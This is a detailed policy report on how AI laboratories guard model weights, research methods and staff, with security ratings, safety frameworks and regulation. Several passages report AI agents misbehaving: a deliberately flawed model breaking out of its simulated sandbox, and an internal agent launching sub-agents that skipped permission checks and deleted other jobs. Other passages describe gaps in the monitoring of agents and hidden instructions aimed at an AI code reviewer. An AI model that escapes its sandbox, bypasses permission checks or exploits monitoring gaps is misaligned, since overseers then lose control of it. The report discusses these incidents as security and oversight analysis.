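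Timing is another difficulty. David Abecassis argues that fully automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits. If the projections are wrong, states would have to strike on early and uncertain evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger but say the race for superintelligence creates it with or without MAIM.

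Better security could also undermine the scheme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. If laboratories became very resistant to hacking, missiles would be the only remaining threat, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. That advice conflicts with the aim of RAND's highest security level, SL5, and would make laboratories that followed it more vulnerable to theft by foreign states.

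Two RAND essays propose reducing the fear of coming second instead. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, so that a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough or an attack on its own AI industry. Building resilience avoids the legal problem, because a state needs no permission to strengthen its own defences. But a state that expects superintelligence to overcome any defence would still have a reason to attack first.

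## How laboratories protect weights, research and staff

A laboratory can seldom recover a stolen model through a court or a treaty, so it has to prevent the theft or notice it while the data are still leaving. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it tries to do so. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI and Meta comes from Financial Times reports of July 2025 and November 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework mostly sets target levels of protection, borrowed from RAND, and gives little detail on individual controls.

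A control on a company's list may not work everywhere in the company. Anthropic listed ten controls for its weights and redacted caveats on six, without identifying the six, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The secrecy is reasonable because attackers would also read the caveats. Anthropic designed these controls to protect against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against a state that specifically targets the company.

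### Weights: copies, interfaces and approvals

The simplest way to protect model weights is to keep fewer copies, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's cloud storage rules stop anyone from writing weights outside its protected area. Anthropic has also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights. Researchers lose some convenience because they can no longer put a model on whichever machine is free.

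However, a laboratory with millions of customers cannot keep just one copy of a model. It runs its models in many data centres, some of them rented, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects its models to become harder to protect as it adds computers from providers whose security varies.

Most staff can use a model through a hardened interface, which accepts only a few kinds of request, such as answering a question or continuing the model's training, and has no command for copying the weights. A thief who takes over a researcher's account can then use the model but not copy it. The protection fails if the interface has a flaw, or if engineers keep another way to reach the weights for repairs. Anthropic also requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, to make it harder for an intruder to impersonate a trusted program.

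Researchers who study the inner workings of models lose most from a hardened interface, because they need to read and change the numbers it hides. Many of them work on safety and look for signs that a model has learned to deceive. A laboratory can add commands for them, but every new command gives attackers something else to exploit.

Anthropic employees who still need access to the weights have to sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission is temporary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this two-party control as a defence against the takeover of any one account. Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance of taking over an employee's account unnoticed. If he needs two accounts and the attempts are independent, his chance falls to 0.25 per cent. But if one infected program gives him both accounts,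 his chance stays close to 5 per cent.

Two-party control also fails if the second person approves everything. Anthropic's programming agent, for example, asks employees to approve certain commands. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and people had stopped paying attention. An engineer who has approved a hundred legitimate requests for weights may likewise approve the next one without checking it closely. For researchers, the main drawback of two-party control is waiting for approval, especially when the only person who can give it is asleep in another time zone.

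### Weights: encryption and hardware

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Someone who controls the machine, such as a corrupt administrator at the company that owns it, may then be able to copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The processor keeps its working memory encrypted, and a separate server gives it the key to the weights only after it proves which software it is running.

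This protection depends on the hardware being secure. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University defeated versions from several chip makers with equipment costing under $1,000, although they needed physical access to the server. Encryption also doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, and it makes faults harder to diagnose because engineers cannot read the memory. OpenAI called for this kind of protection on AI chips in 2024, but that does not show the company uses it. Anthropic's list of ten notable controls does not include it.

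Anthropic lets only approved, company-managed devices sign in to the systems that hold its model weights, and employees' devices run only approved software. The software restriction can block a harmful attachment however it arrived. Anthropic claims only that it stops less sophisticated malware, since a skilled attacker may be able to misuse a program that is already approved. Researchers must also get a new tool approved before they can try it.

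OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which summarises the 2025 Financial Times report. To reach such a computer, an attacker has to enter the building or get somebody to carry a storage device in or out. A laboratory that wants to sell access to a model cannot isolate every copy this way. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to restrict weights to isolated networks, and it regards limits on outgoing traffic as a step towards this.

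### Weights: a cap on outgoing traffic

A cap on outbound traffic protects a large model by making its weights slow to copy out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, which is hardly long enough to investigate an alarm, but about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

| Speed of outgoing traffic | 1 terabyte of weights | The same model compressed to half the size | A message of 4,000 bytes |
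|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 millionths of a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 0.3 thousandths of a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 5 days | 3 thousandths of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 32 thousandths of a second |

The cap on outgoing data cannot be lower than the traffic customers need. Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens a second, at four bytes each. That is 32 megabits a second, enough to transfer the terabyte of weights in about three days. A thief who used all of that capacity would cut off every customer and draw complaints. Hiding the weights among the answers and using only 1 per cent of the capacity would take about 290 days.

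If a laboratory caps only the transfer rate of each connection, a thief can use ten connections at once and cut the time needed to copy the weights out from nine days to 22 hours, so the laboratory has to limit the total rate. A cap also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a memory card and walking out.

The cap also slows legitimate transfers. Engineers would need as long to move a new model to another data centre as a thief would need to steal it, so they need exemptions, which a thief will look for. In 2025 Anthropic called its caps preliminary and experimental, and said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general. It has since set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and Maginative reports a similar rule at OpenAI.

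Even at the slowest speed in the table, an algorithmic insight that fits in one message leaves in a thirtieth of a second.

### Research: who may know and where they may talk

Laboratories protect their methods mainly by limiting which staff know about them. OpenAI's version, called "information tenting", restricts who can see sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only designated team members could discuss it in shared office spaces, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*.

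SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI's security drive accelerated after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Information tenting, which limits staff access to sensitive projects, would have done little to prevent distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using.

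The tents made some people's work very difficult. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. A researcher outside a tent could not get even a single fact her experiment depended on, and everyone inside could see far more than they needed. OpenAI has since refined the system.

Strict divisions within a laboratory can prevent most contact between researchers. If 200 researchers may all talk to each other, there are 19,900 possible pairs. Dividing them into ten closed groups of 20 leaves only 1,900 pairs, a loss of over 90 per cent. Most of the lost pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but nobody knows in advance which ones would. The divisions also mean that a spy in one group would hear about only a tenth of the researchers' work.

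Laboratories also restrict access to parts of their buildings. Constantin, citing a November 2026 Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI has tented spaces, turnstiles and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. The company also requires fingerprint scans in some areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures stop outsiders and curious colleagues from seeing a whiteboard or overhearing a discussion, but they also prevent some of the useful chance meetings that come from sharing an office.

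Restricting access to a room does not stop people who are allowed in, or those who slip in while the door is open. According to Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, the recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room was a $14 circuit board. Whoever put it there exploited the fact that restricted rooms concentrate the most valuable conversations in a few places. Laboratories that use such rooms therefore have to search them regularly and keep out phones and other recording devices.

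### Research: publication, safety and people who leave

Laboratories also protect their methods by publishing less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had toughened its review of papers before publication and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important ones about generative AI. This keeps insights from competitors for a while, but it also gives academic researchers less to build on, and scientists who want credit for their work may go elsewhere.

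Safety research suffers when a laboratory hides its failures as well as its methods, because other laboratories cannot base tests on those failures. After OpenAI published details of how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic used them to build simulations for testing its own models. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained in flawed environments would break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

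Need-to-know rules can also obstruct safety staff inside a company. To find out why a model cheats, they may have to examine how several teams trained it, which is the same overview that compartments are meant to deny a spy. A laboratory can give a few safety researchers access to every compartment, but each of them then becomes a particularly attractive target. Giving outsiders access raises the same problem, though in one case letting an outsider see how the defences worked improved them. ai.rud.is reports that a member of METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

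These rules cannot stop departing researchers from taking their knowledge with them. According to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, Colin Reed, a former American intelligence analyst, compares modern laboratories with Venice. The city moved its glassmakers to the island of Murano in 1291, both to protect their secrets and to reduce the risk of fire. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used a milder method, barring some of its British staff from working for competitors for up to a year after leaving while continuing to pay them. In a fast-moving field, a year may be long enough for an insight to lose much of its value, but it is also a long time for a scientist to be idle. California makes most such bans unenforceable, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot rely on them for their staff in San Francisco.

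### Staff: signing in and getting hired

Phishing-resistant sign-in protects an account even when its owner is fooled by an attacker, because a security key or passkey holds a different secret for each website and does not work on a fake one. Anthropic requires hardware keys. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave individual outside users of its most advanced cyber models until 1 September 2026 to adopt hardware-backed passkeys or lose access to those models. The rule does not cover OpenAI's own staff.

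The best evidence for security keys comes from Google, which began requiring its employees to use them in early 2017. In 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost control of a work account to phishing since then. This is the company's own count, but few security measures have a better record, and the keys cause little inconvenience unless someone loses one.

Attackers can still get round a security key by persuading the help desk to replace one that was supposedly lost, or by infecting a laptop and stealing the session after the user has signed in. Anthropic makes people who use its most powerful cloud accounts sign in again every hour. It also rejects requests for sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a thief with a stolen session cannot simply carry them out from his own computer.

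To stop applicants who use a false identity, an employer can compare their documents with their face live, contact former colleagues at addresses it finds independently, and require new employees to collect their laptops in person. A video call alone is weak protection. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, and the company caught him only when his new laptop began loading malware.

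Meeting applicants in person makes fraud much harder for someone working from another country, but it does not expose a real graduate who uses her own name and secretly works for a state. It makes hiring slower and more expensive, particularly when applicants live far from an office or need a visa to visit one.

### Staff: vetting and monitoring

Vetting looks for signs that a genuine person might become a risk, such as large debts, a hidden second job or close ties to a foreign government. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI has tightened its vetting, and Constantin reports that Anthropic described its vetting as strict. Neither account explains what the companies ask or how many people they reject. A private company also cannot consult the intelligence files that a government can use for a security clearance, and even a clearance misses someone whose problems start after they are hired.

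OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from US intelligence and security agencies. OpenAI hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security. Anthropic hired people from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Former officials know how foreign intelligence services recruit, but they learned their methods at agencies whose staff accept far more intrusion than engineers in San Francisco expect.

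Rules on outside relationships have to cover executives too, since they know the most and colleagues are least likely to question them. Nvidia's board restored Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after his resignation. Albeu reports that the vote was unanimous and the board cited guidance from senior American officials that his return posed no risk to national security. Even if that is right, a company should not have to depend on officials to tell it about an executive's outside relationships.

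Insider monitoring looks for changes in employees' behaviour after they are hired. Software might record that an engineer usually opens 30 files a day, and raise an alarm when she copies 3,000. This can catch hurried theft before a resignation, but it works badly against someone who copies a few files a day for a year.

Most employees who trigger such alarms are innocent. Somebody may copy a large folder because she is changing teams, or search for information about a foreign ministry to prepare for a meeting. An investigation that becomes known can damage her career even after it clears her. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union requires monitoring of staff to be necessary and proportionate, while most American employers have more freedom. A laboratory can reduce the harm by recording access to secrets rather than everything people write, and by letting only a few investigators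 see the names of those flagged.

AI laboratories have a further reason for restraint in monitoring staff, because employees are often the first to learn that a model is dangerous. The software that detects a thief can also identify someone who sends a safety concern to a journalist or a regulator. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI warned him in 2023 after he shared a memo about its poor security with the board, and later dismissed him for an alleged leak. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. If employees think security staff punish complaints, they may also stop telling them about strange requests from outsiders.

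### Staff: nationality

Some people would go further and exclude citizens of hostile states from sensitive work. The best argument for this is that an authoritarian government can threaten relatives who still live in the country, so even a loyal employee may face pressure that her colleagues do not.

A ban by nationality would still be a crude measure. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than came from the United States, judging by where they took their first degree. A laboratory that excluded Chinese researchers would lose many of the people it competes to hire, and it would miss spies of other nationalities. One of the two former Twitter employees charged with acting for Saudi Arabia was an American citizen.

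Suspicion can drive people away even when no rule excludes them. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote in October 2025 that he had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind partly because Anthropic had called China an adversarial nation. He was objecting to the company's public statements rather than its security rules, but invasive checks applied only to Chinese staff could easily have the same effect.

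American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It also protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship, except where another law or a government contract requires employers to discriminate. Export rules complicate this because a company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign citizen, even inside the United States. Laboratories can take a warning from the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that the Justice Department ended in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics had collapsed and critics had accused it of bias. A fairer approach is to ask everyone with access to the weights the same questions about debts, foreign contacts and relatives under threat, and to offer help to anyone who reports pressure.

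### Suppliers

A laboratory cannot write all its own software, so it has to check what it takes from others. Anthropic scans outside components for known faults, verifies that packages are genuine and uses digital signatures to confirm that nobody altered its software while it was being built. These checks stop an attacker who slips a changed file into a download, but not one who breaks into the supplier and adds code before the supplier signs it. Waiting a few days before installing an update gives others time to discover such code, but leaves the laboratory exposed in the meantime if the update fixes a serious flaw.

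The permissions that a supplier's product receives matter as much as its code. A sales tool may ask to read all of a company's email when it needs only a calendar, and it often keeps this access through a token, a stored pass that works without a password or security key. In August 2025 hackers stole such tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The victims' sign-in rules did not stop the hackers because the tokens were already valid. To limit such damage, a laboratory has to give each product only the access it needs, make tokens expire and cancel unused ones. Staff then lose some convenient connections, such as an assistant that can search their email, documents and chat at once.

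Companies that run a laboratory's models need stricter rules than those that supply its calendar software. Anthropic requires such partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including approval by several people, protection against insiders and tests by hired attackers. These terms are useful if the laboratory can inspect the partner or stop using it. In November 2025 OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, which analysed visits to its websites, after an intruder at Mixpanel took names, email addresses and other details of some of OpenAI's business customers. But dropping a supplier does not recover stolen data, and a laboratory can replace an analytics firm much more easily than the company that owns its data centres.

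### Detection and response

Because any of these measures can fail, laboratories also look for intruders who have got past them. Anthropic collects records from across its network in one place, where software searches them for unusual patterns. It also sets traps called honeypots, which are fake files, accounts or machines that no employee has a reason to touch. An alarm from a honeypot is strong evidence of an intruder, although a curious employee could also set it off. An unusual download is weaker evidence because it often has an innocent explanation.

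A laboratory can respond quickly to a breach that it was slow to detect. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. This was probably the unauthorised use of Mythos that Bloomberg reported that month. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But the contractors had already had access to Mythos for about two weeks, so a faster response would have made almost no difference.

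A control can also fail without raising an alarm. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not block requests from about 50,000 people who worked for suppliers and gave feedback on its models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that caused this also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. A theft alarm could fail in the same way, and the best way to find out is to stage a harmless theft and see whether the alarm goes off.

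Laboratories increasingly use AI for this work. At Anthropic, a Claude model checks proposed changes to the company's code for security flaws and for differences between what the author says a change does and what it actually does. It covers research code less consistently than infrastructure. OpenAI says its layers of protection also include AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Boredom can lead an engineer to approve every change, a problem an AI reviewer does not have, but an attacker may hide instructions to the AI in the text it reads.

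Laboratories also need to monitor the AI agents that staff use, since a hijacked agent has much of the access of the employee it works for. In February 2026 a Claude model was checking at least 10 per cent of the programming agent's code edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test the first model caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. However, Anthropic had not tested the next filter, which could discard a real attack before any person saw it.

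ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic checked only 0.2 per cent of some other kinds of internal agent activity in the period covered by the August report. If Anthropic chose which actions to check at random, the chance of a monitor looking at least once at an agent that took 100 harmful actions would have been 18 per cent for those actions (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 harmful actions the chance rises to 86 per cent, but by then the agent could have done a lot of damage.

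Anthropic's monitoring missed one incident because it did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most of the remaining internal use of its most capable agents.

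More monitoring requires keeping more records. Anthropic plans to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It says it has used such records to catch several attackers who were using stolen accounts against their owners. Customers who had been promised that Anthropic would keep none of their data will lose that protection, and a thief who breaks into the stored records would find a month of their conversations.

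### The cost in people and time

In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent the company had expected to need.

A year later, that was no longer enough. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training models, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent two months on this, that amounts to 25 years of engineering work, not counting the researchers' time or the product delays.

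*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a specialist quoted in the Financial Times' December 2026 report on laboratory security, listed isolated systems, supply-chain control and restricted staff access among the measures that slow development. Nuala O'Connor, a former Amazon executive and homeland security official, also sees a cultural obstacle. She told the Financial Times that technology companies are trying to apply corporate rules to a start-up culture in which people believe that rules slow them down. The examples at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this belief is partly correct. A laboratory that accepts the delay may fall behind competitors that do not, and its managers will notice a late product but may never learn of a theft they prevented.

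## How secure the laboratories are judged to be

No leading AI laboratory has published a full independent audit of its security. Several hold certificates under general standards such as ISO 27001, which show that a company manages its risks in an orderly way but not that it could keep out a spy agency. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish, the few break-ins that have become known, and people who have seen confidential assessments.

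### The December 2026 assessment

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. The press accounts do not identify the assessors or describe their method.

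Brianna Rosen, who worked for the White House's National Security Council, supported the rating on the record, saying that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen has studied their security practices, and World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports that she now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also criticised the companies, but her reported remarks are about what they should do and do not include a rating. If Rosen and the two anonymous sources all relied on the same assessments, their agreement adds little support for the rating.

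A company described as "just below SL3" might meet every requirement except a minor one that no thief could exploit, or it might have left a copy of its best model unguarded. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

The headlines about Chinese hackers follow from the definition of SL3. Even a company that fully met SL3 would be vulnerable to a capable state, so the rating is not evidence that any state has broken in.

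Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep cooperating. OpenAI called the security of its models one of its main priorities, according to Newsit. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply, but this is only weak evidence that the rating is right, because a company may not want to discuss its weaknesses in public.

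### Anthropic's own account

According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods.

The admission fits the Financial Times rating well. RAND's SL3 covers insiders in general, while Anthropic claims protection only against the less sophisticated ones, so by its own description it meets much of SL3 but not all of it. This agreement would be weaker evidence for the rating if the assessors had based it on Anthropic's report.

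This part of the report is more credible than a claim of strong security would be, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. Anthropic also said that no leading developer was secure against such attackers. That claim is less credible, since Anthropic cannot inspect other developers' systems and its own shortfall looks better if its competitors share it.

Anthropic expects the problem to get worse, and ai.rud.is summarises two of its reasons: AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences, and each obstacle to distillation or anonymous use makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. The second reason applies mainly to organisations that can both distil a model and steal its weights. A start-up that used to buy Claude's answers through a proxy service cannot easily switch to breaking into a data centre, but a state that wants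 the same abilities can.

The August report also describes the kind of model most worth stealing, the unreleased "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic uses only internally. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anyone who stole it could therefore use it to help develop further models.

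The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, says RAND's highest level, SL5, is mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its AI research completely. If Anthropic is approaching that point at roughly SL3, it is two levels below what the draft recommends. The draft does not yet include measures designed to stop a model from stealing its own weights, though many defences against states would also help with that.

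Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, could have asked outsiders to review the August report. Anthropic gave it that power in April, but according to thezvi, the trust had not used it.

### What the companies promise

Most leading developers publish safety frameworks, in which they state what they will do once their models reach certain abilities. The security promises in the 2025 frameworks differ considerably.

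| Company and date | Ability that triggers the promise | Security promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Significant help to people with basic scientific training in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Protection against most attackers, but not against states that target the company or sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | Controls that meet OpenAI's own "High" standard |
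| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | SL2 |
| | A large acceleration of AI research | SL3 |
| | Full automation of AI research | SL4 |
| Meta, February 2025 | Ability to make a catastrophe possible that would otherwise not be | Protection as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | No specific threshold | Enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state |

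Google DeepMind's promises are the easiest to check against RAND's scale, but one of them, SL2, is surprisingly low. That level is not meant to stop a criminal syndicate or an insider, and a terrorist group that wanted a model's help with a weapon might hire either. Meta's wording would be very hard to enforce because almost any expensive measure could count as commercially impracticable.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Relaxing them makes some sense for a model no more capable than the competitor's, but it does not justify weaker protection for a more advanced one.

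Anthropic has changed its promises the most visibly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The policy sorted those measures into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, contained the security promise in the table.

Version 2.2 also narrowed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had included employees in general among the potential thieves ASL-3 should stop. Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced it had activated ASL-3.

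Critics thought that the new definition might exclude hundreds of people, including some at the cloud companies that run Claude. The reply was that almost none of those people have permission to access the weights. Both can be right, because someone who maintains a server may be able to reach its data without permission, and an insider who steals weights is breaking the rules anyway. The timing does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the older test, though it looks bad. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, before it had established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold.

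The larger change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation in Britain, explains that Anthropic now sets out its security plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The plans include ambitious research projects to reach "unprecedented levels of security". Anthropic commits to pursuing the roadmap's relevant goals once a model reaches the threshold for automated research. The company says the goals are not hard commitments, though missing one would reflect poorly on it.

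Under the old policy, an outsider could in principle have shown that Anthropic broke its commitment by training a dangerous model without the required protection. The new policy allows the company to miss a security goal, disclose this and continue. It also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, which gives the public more information, such as the August admission about states.

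### Independent ratings

Ratings by outsiders mostly measure the quality of the laboratories' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The totals ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Anthropic scored 10 per cent on whether each risk threshold comes with a measurable standard for containing the model. It had estimated how much of its resources should go to security, but had set no numerical target for the security itself.

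The criticism is fair, because a company can spend 10 per cent of its budget on security and still have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. But a low score for a company's document is poor evidence that its servers are insecure, since a careful company might write vaguely to avoid helping attackers. A careless company might also score well because its document is well written.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety in general. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai a D, and Alibaba a D−. The panel used public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Security was only a small part of what it considered, so the grades are weak evidence of which company would be hardest to steal from.

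An expert proposal for regulation, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states that no company was meeting SL3 in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, is more cautious, concluding that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It notes that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promise.

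These judgements agree with each other and with the Financial Times, but they are probably not independent. The field has few specialists, they read each other's work, and most of them use RAND's scale. No organisation certifies companies against that scale, so two assessors could rate the same laboratory a level apart. A convincing rating would need an assessor allowed to trace every copy of the weights, question staff and attempt a theft, including through suppliers such as those that let Cathedral into Anthropic's staff chat.

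No public assessment of the other laboratories is as specific as the one in December. Google has decades of experience defending itself against states, and its early use of security keys was impressive, yet it did not stop Linwei Ding from uploading its files for a year. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, so nobody needs to steal those, but their unreleased models, methods and customer data still need protection. The DeepSeek database that anyone could open in January 2025 suggests that at least one of these laboratories had neglected basic security.

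### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the act. A company that signs it must name the kinds of attacker its security should stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state and the company's own insiders. It must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused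 to sign. Meta must still comply with the act and find its own way to prove that it does.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It issued requests for information that month, but a request is an early step and does not mean the company has broken the law.

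American law relies more on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. A company that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes companies' promises enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to promise little.

California requires laboratories to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the laboratory would have five days to report the theft under the European code but might never have to report it under California's rule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives companies only 72 hours to report an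 incident.

Congress may replace these state laws. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn the California and New York approach into federal law. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, who had not yet read the whole bill, reports that it would permanently override state laws and leave enforcement to a new official in the Commerce Department. If that official chose not to enforce the law, California, New York and Illinois could not step in.

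Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law. It wants the law to require a risk report at least every six months, and concedes that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI.

### Compulsory standards, government help and the cost of isolation

Neuberger would go beyond disclosure. She told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

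The economic argument for compelling laboratories to improve their security is that a laboratory bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose better security would cost $500 million and make a theft five percentage points less likely, and that a theft would cost the laboratory $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The laboratory would refuse to pay for the security because it would save only $100 million on average, even though society as a whole would save $1.1 billion. These figures are invented, but society would lose more than the laboratory from the theft of any model that could help somebody build a weapon or attack a hospital.

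Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says developers lack. A warning that a particular state can break into a particular kind of server would help a laboratory more than general advice to be careful. However, agencies would probably tell only a few employees with security clearances, who might then have to ask colleagues to replace equipment without explaining why.

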